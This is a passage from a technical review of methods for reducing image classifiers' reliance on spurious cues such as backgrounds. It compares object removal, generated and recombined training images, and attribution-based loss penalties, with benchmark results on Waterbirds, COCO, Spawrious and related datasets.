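| Mean average precision, COCO | 64.1% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| Balanced average precision | 46.2% | 47.3% | 44.7% |
| Change in average recall gap | – | −14.2% | +9.7% |
| Change in average hallucination gap | – | −28.1% | +25.7% |
| Mean average precision, UnRel | 38.9% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Mean average precision, SpatialSense | 20.3% | 20.7% | 18.6% |

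SPIRE reduced the recall gap by about 14% and the hallucination gap by about 28%. Balanced average precision rose for 21 of the 29 patterns. The overall gain of 1.1 points is small but twice the standard deviation across trials, and performance on ordinary COCO images fell by only 0.4 points.

The gaps can shrink much more than accuracy improves, because a repair may lower accuracy on Both while raising it on Just Main. This happened with the racket classifier. SPIRE reduced its average recall gap by 31.4% and its average hallucination gap by 25.0%, but raised balanced average precision by only 0.6 points.

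The gain of 2.4 points on UnRel is modest but larger than its standard deviation of 1.3. The other transfer result, on SpatialSense, is less persuasive because the gain of 0.4 points is smaller than its standard deviation of 0.5, so anyone who retrains a classifier once could easily see no improvement there.

Feature splitting did worse here than in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, who reported a rise from 42.0% to 52.1% on UnRel. Their result covers only three categories and comes from a larger network, ResNet-50. Plumb and colleagues suggest that splitting the features in half is less suitable when the classifier has many patterns to unlearn. Comparing the average changes in the gaps with the median changes, which were reductions of 5.9% and 6.9%, shows that feature splitting helped slightly with a typical pattern but made some others much worse.

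### Runways and streets

The largest improvement came from a task in which SPIRE could not change the label. Plumb and colleagues selected COCO images whose captions mention a runway or a street, but not both. The training set had 1,134 runway images and 12,543 street images. Removing every airplane from a runway image changed the classifier's prediction 50.7% of the time.

SPIRE raised balanced average precision from 48.9% to 83.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points over sixteen trials. It reduced the average recall gap by 82.1% and the average hallucination gap by 75.5%. On the original mix of images, average precision fell from 95.0% to 92.8%. Feature splitting left balanced average precision almost unchanged at 47.8%.

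This gain is far too large to be noise, and it occurred even though grey boxes remained correlated with runways. There was much more room for improvement here than on COCO's objects, since the ordinary classifier's score fell by about half when airplanes stopped being useful. SPIRE also had only one pattern to repair. Balancing can therefore work very well, but the COCO average better indicates its effect on many patterns at once. In a separate experiment on skin lesions, a version of SPIRE also reduced reliance on coloured stickers.

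### Generating images instead of covering objects

Image generators can now produce more natural pictures than a grey box or a pasted cut-out, but changing one object often requires changes elsewhere. If a program removes a skier and leaves the skis where they were, they may float in the air. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, address this by generating a new picture that resembles the original. Their method, DecoupleGen, has four steps:

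1. Take a training image with masks for the object and its usual companion, such as a handbag and a person.
2. Fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on this image, so that it learns a new word for the rest of the scene.
3. Use that word in a prompt that asks for the handbag in this scene without the person, or with something else such as a dog.
4. Run a segmentation model on the result and keep the image only if it contains the handbag and no person.

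The table shows mean average precision for the 20 affected COCO categories. The classifier is a ResNet50, and training updates all its layers.

| Method | Generated images | Companion absent | Companion present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 24.1% | 64.8% |
| More weight on rare images | 0 | 28.2% | 59.9% |
| Feature splitting | 0 | 26.8% | 64.1% |
| Inpainting with Stable Diffusion | 18,000 | 25.3% | 64.8% |
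| DecoupleGen | 18,000 | 27.2% | 65.6% |
| DecoupleGen | 96,000 | 29.5% | 66.4% |

With 96,000 images, DecoupleGen improved both scores, whereas the methods without generated images improved one and lowered the other. With the same number of images, it also did better than inpainting, whose gain of 1.2 points was about the size of its reported spread. The final check also raised the score without the companion, which was 27.2% with the check and 25.7% when Liang and colleagues instead chose at random from all the generated images.

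The score with the companion was still much higher than the score without it, by 36.9 points under DecoupleGen compared with 40.7 under ordinary training. Part of this difference may come from the measure, since average precision tends to be lower when fewer test images contain the object. But the ratio that Singh and colleagues use to measure dependence on a companion improved for only 3 of 14 categories, compared with 8 for feature splitting. DecoupleGen seems to have improved the classifier's general recognition of the objects more than it reduced reliance on their companions.

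Liang and colleagues did not include SPIRE in their comparison, and they did not choose the number of images to make the objects independent. The generator also introduced new correlations. For example, it often placed wine glasses with dining tables. Gairola and colleagues point to a related weakness in earlier methods that paste or generate objects. These methods choose objects according to which ones naturally occur together, so they add variety without breaking the correlation.

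Automatic removal also needs checking. According to *CrimEdit* (2025), ordinary inpainting models often put random new objects into the area they are meant to clear, which could make the new label wrong. Newer removal models learn from pairs of images with and without an object, and can also remove its visual effects, such as shadows. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* describes a more cautious procedure for COCO that enlarges each mask slightly to catch leftover pixels at the edge and skips images with more than ten annotated objects. This makes the edits cleaner but leaves the most crowded scenes out of the training set.

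In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) generate images for rare combinations without masks or labels for the spurious feature. They divide each class into clusters of similar images, teach Stable Diffusion a word for each cluster, and generate more images for the smaller clusters. For example, if a class had clusters of 900 and 100 images, the smaller one would get nine times as many new images, so adding 1,000 in total would bring both to 1,000. They then train a classifier on the real and generated images together, and retrain its final layer on a separate generated set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters.

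SAGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 89.5%. A method that retrains the final layer on real images with known groups reached 92.9%, so SAGE achieved most of the gain without group labels. However, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a small cluster may reflect an unusual pose or lighting instead of a spurious feature. They also describe an earlier method, FFR, that deals with artifacts in generated images by training first on a balanced set of those images and then on real photographs. The classifier therefore never trains on a mixture in which the artifacts could help predict the label.

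## What does pasting objects onto new backgrounds achieve?

SPIRE balances the four splits by editing one named object, so it needs masks of that object. When the spurious feature is the background, masks of the object to be detected are enough. For example, one can cut each bird out of its Waterbirds photograph, fill the hole, and paste the bird onto another photograph's background. If the choice of background does not depend on the type of bird, water no longer helps predict a waterbird.

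### What if no training image breaks the correlation?

Recombination can work even when every training image fits the spurious correlation, because it creates the missing combinations of object and background. Without its 240 mismatched images, Waterbirds still has 1,057 waterbirds and 3,498 land backgrounds, which can be combined into about 3.7 million pictures of waterbirds on land.

Methods that reweight or retrain on existing groups have no such pictures. Sagawa and colleagues introduced group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest loss of any group. During training, it raises the weight of groups with a high loss.

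Deep feature reweighting (DFR) first trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only the final layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) explains that DFR assumes the network has already learned features of the object and the final layer only needs to use them better.

Neither method helps much if the mismatched groups are empty. A classifier that uses only the background classifies both remaining groups correctly, so changing their weights does not penalise it. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) notes that both methods also work poorly when the mismatched groups are very small or unknown.

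### One copy keeps the object, another loses it

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, make two edited copies of each training image. The factual copy keeps the object and replaces its surroundings, so the label stays the same. The counterfactual copy keeps the surroundings and replaces the object, so the label should no longer apply. With an image *x*, a mask *m* that is 1 on the object, and fill *f*:

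factual copy = *x* ⊙ *m* + *f* ⊙ (1 − *m*)

counterfactual copy = *f* ⊙ *m* + *x* ⊙ (1 − *m*)

If *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to the original label, the loss has three terms:

loss = −log *P*(original) − log *P*(factual) − log(1 − *P*(counterfactual))

The third term penalises a classifier for predicting an object that is missing from the image. If the classifier assigns "waterbird" a 90% probability for an image of an empty lake, the term is −log 0.1, or 2.3. At 10%, the term is 0.1.

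With two classes, 1 − *P*(waterbird) equals *P*(landbird), so the third term in effect labels the empty lake "landbird". Each lake then appears once with each label, so the lake alone no longer predicts the label. With more than two classes, the term lowers the probability of the original class without assigning a replacement label.

Chang and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with the mismatched training images included. The accuracies below are for test images with matching and mismatched backgrounds.

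| Training | Matching | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| With factual copies, surroundings replaced by noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| With counterfactual copies, object inpainted | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| With both | 94.8% | 89.6% |

When Chang and colleagues filled the hole in the counterfactual copies with noise or shuffled pixels instead of inpainting it, accuracy on mismatched images fell to 73.2% and 71.7% respectively, lower than with ordinary training. One likely reason is that the classifier could satisfy the third term by recognising the fill, without learning to ignore the lake.

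Factual copies also seem to improve accuracy more than counterfactual copies do, but to reduce reliance on the background less. On ImageNet-9, factual copies with shuffled surroundings raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 51.5% to 57.1%, while inpainted counterfactual copies raised it to 53.3%. When Chang and colleagues gave each object a background from a specific wrong class, the probability of that class rose by 10.1 points under ordinary training, 9.2 with factual copies and 7.4 with counterfactual ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) uses both kinds of image in a later training method.

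### How AutoBackSwap works

Chang and colleagues need a mask or bounding box for every image they edit. AutoBackSwap, the method that Roder and Schweighofer introduced in 2026, learns to find the object from a few hundred coarsely labelled images:

1. A person marks the patches that contain the bird in 287 training photographs.
2. A small network, the detector, learns from these labels and scores every patch in the full training set.
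3. The method applies two cutoffs to the scores. A strict cutoff selects the patches to cut out as the bird, so that little background comes with it. A looser one selects the patches to clear from the background, so that no part of the bird stays behind.
4. An inpainting network fills the cleared area.
5. During training, the method repeatedly draws a bird, rotates, resizes and shifts it, and pastes it onto a randomly drawn background. The new picture keeps the bird's label.

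The classifier trains on these composites with the ordinary loss. Once trained, it takes unedited photographs and no longer needs the detector, which avoids the extra computation and errors of masking every new image.

The background can be sampled in several ways. If the backgrounds are labelled, one can choose land or water with equal probability and then pick a picture of that type. To avoid needing these labels, Roder and Schweighofer choose one of the two bird classes with equal probability and take the background from a photograph of that class. This gives roughly the same mix because nearly all waterbirds appear on water. One can also sample uniformly from all backgrounds, about three quarters of which show land.

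All three methods choose the background without regard to the bird that will be pasted onto it, so all three break the correlation between bird and background. They differ only in how common each background is. Without mismatched training images, worst-group accuracy was 92.2% with the first two methods and 91.7% with the third, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

### Waterbirds with and without the mismatched groups

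Roder and Schweighofer compared the methods on a ResNet50 and reported worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Mismatched images in training | No mismatched images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Random guessing would get 50% on this two-class task. A score far below 50% means the background misled the classifier on most images in the worst group. Dropping the 240 mismatched images lowered DFR's score by 75.6 points and AutoBackSwap's by only 0.8.

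AutoBackSwap's lead is much less certain when mismatched images are available. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists 91.6% for Group DRO and 92.3% for DFR on the same dataset. Roder and Schweighofer used overall accuracy to decide when to stop training, which may have lowered Group DRO's score. AutoBackSwap's 2.3-point lead over DFR could therefore come from the training recipe.

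The advantage without mismatched images is too large for such differences to explain easily. It also held for a vision transformer, where AutoBackSwap reached 89.8%, compared with 45.5% for the method of Chang and colleagues and 21.4% for ordinary training. Roder and Schweighofer did not retune the settings for the transformer, so the low score for Chang and colleagues' method may partly reflect poor settings.

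Waterbirds also suits this remedy unusually well because its test images are birds pasted onto backgrounds, much like the composites that AutoBackSwap uses for training. Chang and colleagues left background swapping out of their ImageNet-9 comparison because they considered a similar advantage unfair.

### Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles

Spawrious avoids that objection because a text-to-image model generated each picture as a whole. The task is to recognise four dog breeds on six kinds of background. In the one-to-one tasks, 90% of each breed's training images show one background and the rest show a background common to all four breeds. The test images pair the breeds with different backgrounds.

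In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds appear on one pair of backgrounds and the other two on another pair. In every training image, the background therefore narrows the answer to two breeds. The test set swaps the background pairs between the breeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with CLIP for comparison.

| Task | Ordinary | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
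| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 90.3% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 79.9% |

Group DRO beat ordinary training on all three one-to-one tasks, where images with the common background provide some exceptions to the spurious correlation, but not on the many-to-many tasks. Among the trained methods, AutoBackSwap scored best on four of the six tasks, and Chang and colleagues' method scored best on the other two. On the easiest task, AutoBackSwap did no better than ordinary training. On the medium and hard many-to-many tasks, the difference between AutoBackSwap's score and that of Chang and colleagues'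 method is smaller than the spread between AutoBackSwap's runs.

Roder and Schweighofer also built Spurious Vehicles, a set of 4,096 generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, with the same kind of swap as the many-to-many tasks. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, DFR 9.2% and Group DRO 4.8%. Chang and colleagues' method reached 87.5%, AutoBackSwap with its learned detector 87.2%, and AutoBackSwap with full segmentation masks instead of the detector 90.1%. These last three scores are hard to rank because they had spreads of two to three points over three runs.

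### Do large pretrained models avoid the problem?

Roder and Schweighofer tested three large models without training them on any of these tasks. CLIP chose the class name that best matched the image. SAM 3, a segmentation model, marked the area that matched each class name, and the name with the largest area became the prediction. Qwen3-VL answered a written question, and its score fell sharply without an instruction to ignore the background.

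On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, 38.0% for SAM 3 and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL. All three did worse than a classifier trained in the ordinary way with the mismatched images included. But on three of the six Spawrious tasks, both CLIP and Qwen3-VL beat every specially trained classifier.

Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in these models' training data, and that breeds are not strongly linked there to the backgrounds in Spawrious. The second suggestion is plausible, since CLIP never trained on the misleading Spawrious pairs, so the test does not reverse anything it learned from them. But they did not examine the training data, and other differences between the tasks could matter.

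CLIP's low overall accuracy on Waterbirds suggests that it may have had trouble with the category names as well as the backgrounds. "Corgi" is an ordinary caption for a photograph, but people seldom label a picture "landbird". Asking CLIP to choose among bird species, and then sorting the species into landbirds and waterbirds, would help separate the effect of the names from that of the backgrounds.

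### From constructed images to natural photographs

Chang and colleagues tested their edits on 57,868 images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. The classifier had to recognise animals at locations it had not seen in training. Ordinary training scored 70.2 on a ranking measure (AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Swapping backgrounds scored 70.8, a gain smaller than the spread between runs, and combining counterfactual copies with shuffled surroundings scored 72.3. The background swap was cruder than AutoBackSwap's because it filled the new background with repeated rectangles from another photograph.

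*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) tested recombination on all of ImageNet. A segmentation model finds the labelled object, and an inpainting model removes it from its background. During training, the method pastes each object at a random position and varying size onto a background from any class. The steps below build on each other. The accuracies are for a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

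| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 79.1% |
| Objects pasted onto unedited photographs | 31.6% |
| Also varying the object's size | 43.0% |
| Also removing the original object from the background | 68.7% |
| Also mixing in ordinary photographs | 81.2% |
| Full method | 81.4% |

Simple pasting did great harm, partly because the background photograph still contained its own object, which made the correct label unclear. Mixing in ordinary photographs also helped, probably because a network trained only on composites handles real pictures poorly. AutoBackSwap uses only composites, so its results on Waterbirds may not carry over to natural photographs unless training also includes some ordinary ones. However, including them brings back some of the correlation that the composites remove.

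The gains from ForAug varied with the network and the rest of the training setup. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 81.1% for the larger ViT-B and from 78.3% to 78.8% for a ResNet-50, but did not improve for ViT-S with heavier augmentation (80.1% before, 80.0% after). On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, ViT-B gained 16 points. Nauen and colleagues also found that the accuracy gap between common and unusual backgrounds shrank for all the transformers they tested, including on natural photographs of animals. ForAug also changes the position and size of objects, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to new backgrounds.

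MetaShift offers a small natural test in which no training photograph breaks the correlation. Cats appear with sofas and beds, dogs with benches and bikes, and the test shows both with shelves. Yadav and colleagues keep the animal and have an image generator paint four new backgrounds. They first train the network to give similar features to the same animal on different backgrounds, and then train it to classify with Group DRO. Noohdani and colleagues need no masks. They hide the pixels with the lowest attribution scores until the loss rises sharply, and combine what is left with parts of an image from another class. Yadav and colleagues list these worst-group accuracies:

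| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++, foxes and wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Noohdani and colleagues | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

On MetaShift, both recombination methods did clearly better than DFR, although the test has only 460 images. It is also milder than a test that swaps the two animals' backgrounds, because its shelf backgrounds are new for both cats and dogs. On NICO++, the new method and DFR performed almost equally well. Foxes and wolves appear on the same four kinds of background in the training data, so this test measures how well a method handles new conditions more than how well it breaks a correlation.

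The generated images were not enough by themselves. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the step that aligns features across backgrounds, their Waterbirds score fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% they list for Group DRO without generated images.

### Does it matter if the picture is implausible?

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds puts ducks in forests and trucks in living rooms, often at the wrong scale. Nauen and colleagues compared three choices of background on a smaller version of ImageNet: the object's original background, one from the same class, and one from any class. Using backgrounds from any class gave the highest accuracy, even though it produced the strangest pictures.

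Odd composites probably do little harm because the same rough edges and unlikely scenes appear in every class and so do not help predict the label. Choosing only plausible backgrounds would restore part of the correlation, since a plausible background for a duck usually contains water. Roder and Schweighofer still warn that unrealistic training pictures could cause failures that their benchmarks do not cover, and advise checking the composites before using such a classifier where safety matters.

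### What pasting cannot fix

Changing the background doesn't remove a cue that is part of the cut-out. If the mask of a racket includes the player's hand, every composite will also show the hand. Coarse patches make this more likely. ForAug may favour a mask that includes the hand, because it selects masks partly by how confidently existing classifiers recognise the cut-out, and those classifiers may rely on the hand.

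Some cues are properties of the object itself. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise hair colour, which is correlated with hair volume, and no mask can separate the two. Noohdani and colleagues reached 81.9% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, well above ordinary training (41.7%) but below DFR (88.3%) and Group DRO (88.9%), which use group labels.

Chang and colleagues suggest editing such a property directly. If blue objects usually belong to the same class, one could recolour the objects at random to make factual copies, and use blue images without the object's shape as counterfactual ones. Unlike replacing the background, this requires knowing the cue beforehand.

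Pasting also removes useful context, such as the habitats that helped Janouskova and colleagues' classifier to recognise fungi. Training on fungi with random backgrounds would make a classifier ignore habitat, which is a loss if the classifier is then used on fungi in the same habitats.

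## Can a classifier be trained to look at the object?

Removing objects and swapping backgrounds both change the training images. Another approach leaves the images unchanged and adds a penalty to the loss that grows when the prediction depends on pixels outside the object's mask. This requires no inpainting and leaves no grey boxes. However, it needs an attribution map that correctly shows what the classifier uses, and much of the evidence against these penalties concerns whether the maps do this.

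### Penalising the gradient outside the mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty on the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. For one image, their loss is

loss = −log *P*(correct label) + λ₁ × Σ(*A* × *g*)² + λ₂ × Σθ²

- The first term is the ordinary loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability.
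- The second term is the penalty. *A* is 1 for each pixel that someone has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and *g* is the gradient, at that pixel, of the summed log-probabilities of all classes. The sum runs over pixels.
- The third term is a common penalty on the size of the network's weights θ.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, one on the racket and one on the player, and both have the value 1. A classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score *s*, and reports a racket with probability *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). The gradient at the player's pixel is that pixel's weight times (1 − 2*p*). The table compares two such classifiers, with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.0001.

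| | Uses both pixels | Uses only the racket |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (racket, player) | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Probability of a racket | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| First term | 0.0486 | 0.0486 |
| Penalty | 0.0328 | 0 |
| Third term | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| Total | 0.0819 | 0.0495 |

The two classifiers make the same prediction, so the labels are no basis for choosing between them. The third term slightly favours the classifier that uses the player, because that classifier spreads its weight over two pixels. Only the penalty favours the classifier that uses the racket alone.

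The example also shows that the penalty can miss a classifier's reliance on the player. When the classifier is undecided, *p* is 0.5 and the gradient is zero, no matter how large the weight on the player is.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network trained normally got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the level for digits without squares.

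The weight λ₁ is hard to choose, because a classifier that uses the spurious pattern may score better on held-out images that also contain it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

They also proposed a version for cases where nobody knows which pixels to mark. It trains one network, marks the pixels where that network's gradients are largest, and trains a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy. A person still has to judge which of the resulting networks uses the right evidence.

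### Penalising a whole region

A gradient describes small changes to single pixels, but a player is a pattern of many pixels. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, therefore used contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen region through the network and splits each class score into two parts:

score = contribution of the region + everything else

The penalty is the distance between the region's contribution and a target value, which is zero if the region should not matter. The contribution includes interactions between the region's pixels. It also comes from an ordinary forward pass, whereas a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes more time and memory. However, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that contextual decomposition needs its own rule for every type of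 layer, which may make it hard to use with attention-based networks.

The table shows the results of Rieger and colleagues. The first two rows give accuracy, and the third gives AUC.

| Test | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| Skin lesions without patches | 87 | 75 | 89 |

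In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training set, and the colours are inverted in the test set. Since there is no region to mark, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, which can show colour but not shape. This improved test accuracy where the gradient penalty did not, but only to 31%, which is still poor for such an easy task.

The skin-lesion photographs show coloured patches in about half of the benign cases and in none of the malignant ones. Contextual decomposition raised the score on these photographs by two points, but simply leaving those with patches out of training raised it by one. The gradient penalty scored low, but this is weak evidence against it because memory limits kept Rieger and colleagues from searching widely for good settings.

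### Specifying what should matter

Both penalties tell a classifier what to ignore. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) uses pairs of examples to show it what should change the answer. The two examples in a pair are similar but have different labels, and one can create such a pair by masking part of an image. The extra loss compares the gradient with the difference between the two examples:

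loss = 1 − cosine similarity(gradient, difference)

In the two-pixel example, removing the racket changes only the first pixel, so the difference points along (1, 0). The classifier with weights 1 and 2 has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with that direction and a loss of 0.55. The classifier with weights 3 and 0 has a loss of zero. Since cosine similarity does not depend on the gradient's length, a network cannot lower this loss by shrinking all its gradients, though it can lower the penalty of Ross and colleagues that way.

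### Rewarding attention on the object

The most recent of these methods also says where a classifier should look. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, start from a Grad-CAM map, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and calculate two averages:

α = average value of the map inside the object's mask

β = average value of the map outside it

They then train the network with

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (β − α)

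Suppose the object covers 20 of 100 pixels, and the map averages 0.6 on the object and 0.2 elsewhere. With λ = 1, the value that Hundal and colleagues used, the added term is −0.4. Because α and β are averages per pixel, not shares of the total, the background can still hold most of the map's total, here 16 of 28 units, or 57%.

The term is lowest when the map is 1 over the whole object and 0 everywhere else, so it also penalises a classifier that recognises a cat by its ears alone. Hundal and colleagues chose this because they consider a decision more reliable if it draws on the whole object.

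They tested six networks on photographs of pets, photographs of flowers, and breast ultrasound images. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with a method that takes its target regions from CLIP instead of from masks. The table shows the results for the 37 breeds in the pet dataset. Overlap is the area shared by the map and the mask, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Network | Overlap: ordinary | Overlap: CLIP regions | Overlap: CAMAL | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: CLIP regions | Accuracy: CAMAL |
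|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.8% | 2.5% | 67.2% | 73.9% | 73.1% | 78.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.7% | 3.8% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 81.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.8% | 4.4% | 71.3% | 83.4% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.9% | 3.2% | 79.9% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 84.0% |
| SwinV2-T | 8.9% | 5.1% | 73.4% | 89.4% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| MaxViT-T | 7.5% | 4.8% | 73.9% | 93.8% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

CAMAL moved the maps onto the animals in every network. Across all three datasets, it had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of 18 comparisons, with the largest gains mostly in weaker networks. But it beat the CLIP-based method in only 9 of 18, even though that method's maps barely overlapped the object. Correct map placement therefore seems to explain little of the gain in accuracy.

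Hundal and colleagues also checked whether the maps show what the networks use. They deleted pixels in order of their value on the map and recorded how quickly the network lost confidence, then restored pixels to an empty image in the same order. In the restoration test, CAMAL's score was 35.3% higher than the CLIP-based method's but only 6.4% higher than ordinary training's. The larger difference is therefore mostly due to how poor the CLIP-based maps were.

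All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiments cannot show whether CAMAL reduces reliance on a spurious pattern. CAMAL increased training time by 5% or less for ResNet-18 and by between 30% and 73% for the other networks. It does not increase the time needed to classify a new image.

### Can the map change without the decision?

A saliency map is plausible if it agrees with what a person has marked, and faithful if it shows what the prediction depends on. A penalty on the map directly rewards plausibility, but it changes the classifier's behaviour only to the extent that the map is faithful. Training may therefore change the map but leave the predictions much the same.

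Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this with images that contain either one or two crosses. A small box sits in one bottom corner for one cross and in the other corner for two, and the test images reverse this rule. A network that relies on the box therefore gets an AUC of 0, where 50 is chance. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

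- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. This gradient need not vanish when the classifier is undecided.
- Masked training, which scrambles the pixels outside the crosses in every training image.
- ActDiff, which penalises the distance between the network's features for the full image and for the scrambled copy.
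- An adversarial version of ActDiff, in which a second network tries to tell the two sets of features apart and the classifier learns to prevent this.

The ordinary network scored close to 0. Both gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the network never reached the best performance. ActDiff, masked training and the adversarial version all learned to count the crosses, though the adversarial version did so with more difficulty.

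Masked training is the most informative case. The network had never seen a box in a fixed corner, so it could not have learned the rule, and it did well on the test. Its attribution maps still highlighted the box, so someone who judged the network by those maps would have wrongly rejected it.

Among the other methods, better maps went with better test scores on the crosses. On two tasks that Viviano and colleagues built from real medical images, the methods helped when the test data differed from the training data, but the networks with the most plausible maps did not reliably generalise best. This may be because the cause of the errors had no clear location, in which case no mask could have separated it from the evidence that doctors use.

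### Why a gradient penalty acts only locally

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why gradient penalties can fail. The penalty makes the classifier insensitive to small changes around each training image, but removing a player from the image is a large change.

For example, let *x* be 1 when a player is present and 0 when absent, and suppose the player adds 4 × (3*x*² − 2*x*³) to the racket score. The slope is 24*x*(1 − *x*), which is zero at 0 and 1. Every training image has one of these two values, so the penalty is zero for all of them, even though removing the player lowers the score by 4.

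A smoother function could not rise by 4 and be flat at both ends. Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models whose smoothness one can set directly. Even if the gradient for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the prediction can change elsewhere by an amount that shrinks only as the model becomes smoother. They saw the same effect in a small neural network with two inputs. Its decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant input near each training point but curved between the points, and strong smoothing straightened it. But strong smoothing also makes it harder to use fine details of the object, so accuracy may suffer.

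Their replacement changes the irrelevant pixels during training and requires the prediction to stay correct. With *m* equal to 1 on the object, as before, the loss is

loss = ordinary loss on *x* + *w* × highest loss on *x* + ε ⊙ (1 − *m*)

where ε is any change of at most κ per pixel and *w* sets the weight of the second term. Nobody can try every possible change, so Heo and colleagues use three approximations. One averages the loss over random noise. Another searches for a harmful change by following the gradient in small steps. The third calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the loss, but works well only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

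For this method, they prove an upper limit on how much the prediction can change when the irrelevant feature does:

change ≤ 2 × *C* × *r* × δ × *f*

Here *r* measures how sharply the function can bend, δ is the largest possible change in the feature, and *f* is the largest value of the function. *C* measures the largest distance, along the irrelevant feature, between an input and the nearest input that the model handles well. Better training lowers *C*, so it can make the prediction stable without making the function smoother.

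The method works less well when there are many irrelevant pixels. Suppose that *D* irrelevant pixels all equal the correct answer in training, while one relevant pixel equals the correct answer plus random noise with variance 1/*K*. A linear model trained with random noise added to the irrelevant pixels gives the relevant pixel a weight of *K* ÷ (*K* + *D*). For *K* = 10, this weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant pixels and about 0.01 with 1,000. Many noisy irrelevant pixels can therefore together outweigh the relevant one, and a photograph's background has far more than 1,000 pixels.

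Heo and colleagues therefore combine the perturbations with a gradient penalty. They report that the combination made 20% to 90% fewer errors than the best earlier method on one synthetic and three real datasets. This suggests that a gradient penalty can help when added to another method, even where it is not enough alone.

### Matching features instead of maps

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, avoid attribution maps altogether. They also argue that an added penalty can pull the network's weights in the opposite direction from the ordinary loss, so that the two partly cancel out. Their method therefore alternates between two steps:

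1. Update the whole network with the ordinary loss.
2. Blank out everything except a marked region and compute the network's features for this copy. Then update a single extra layer, between the features and the final classifier, so that its output for the full image resembles the features of the copy.

The marked region can be smaller than the object. Tao and Shokri marked only the beak to separate Indigo Buntings from Blue Grosbeaks, which look alike except for beak size.

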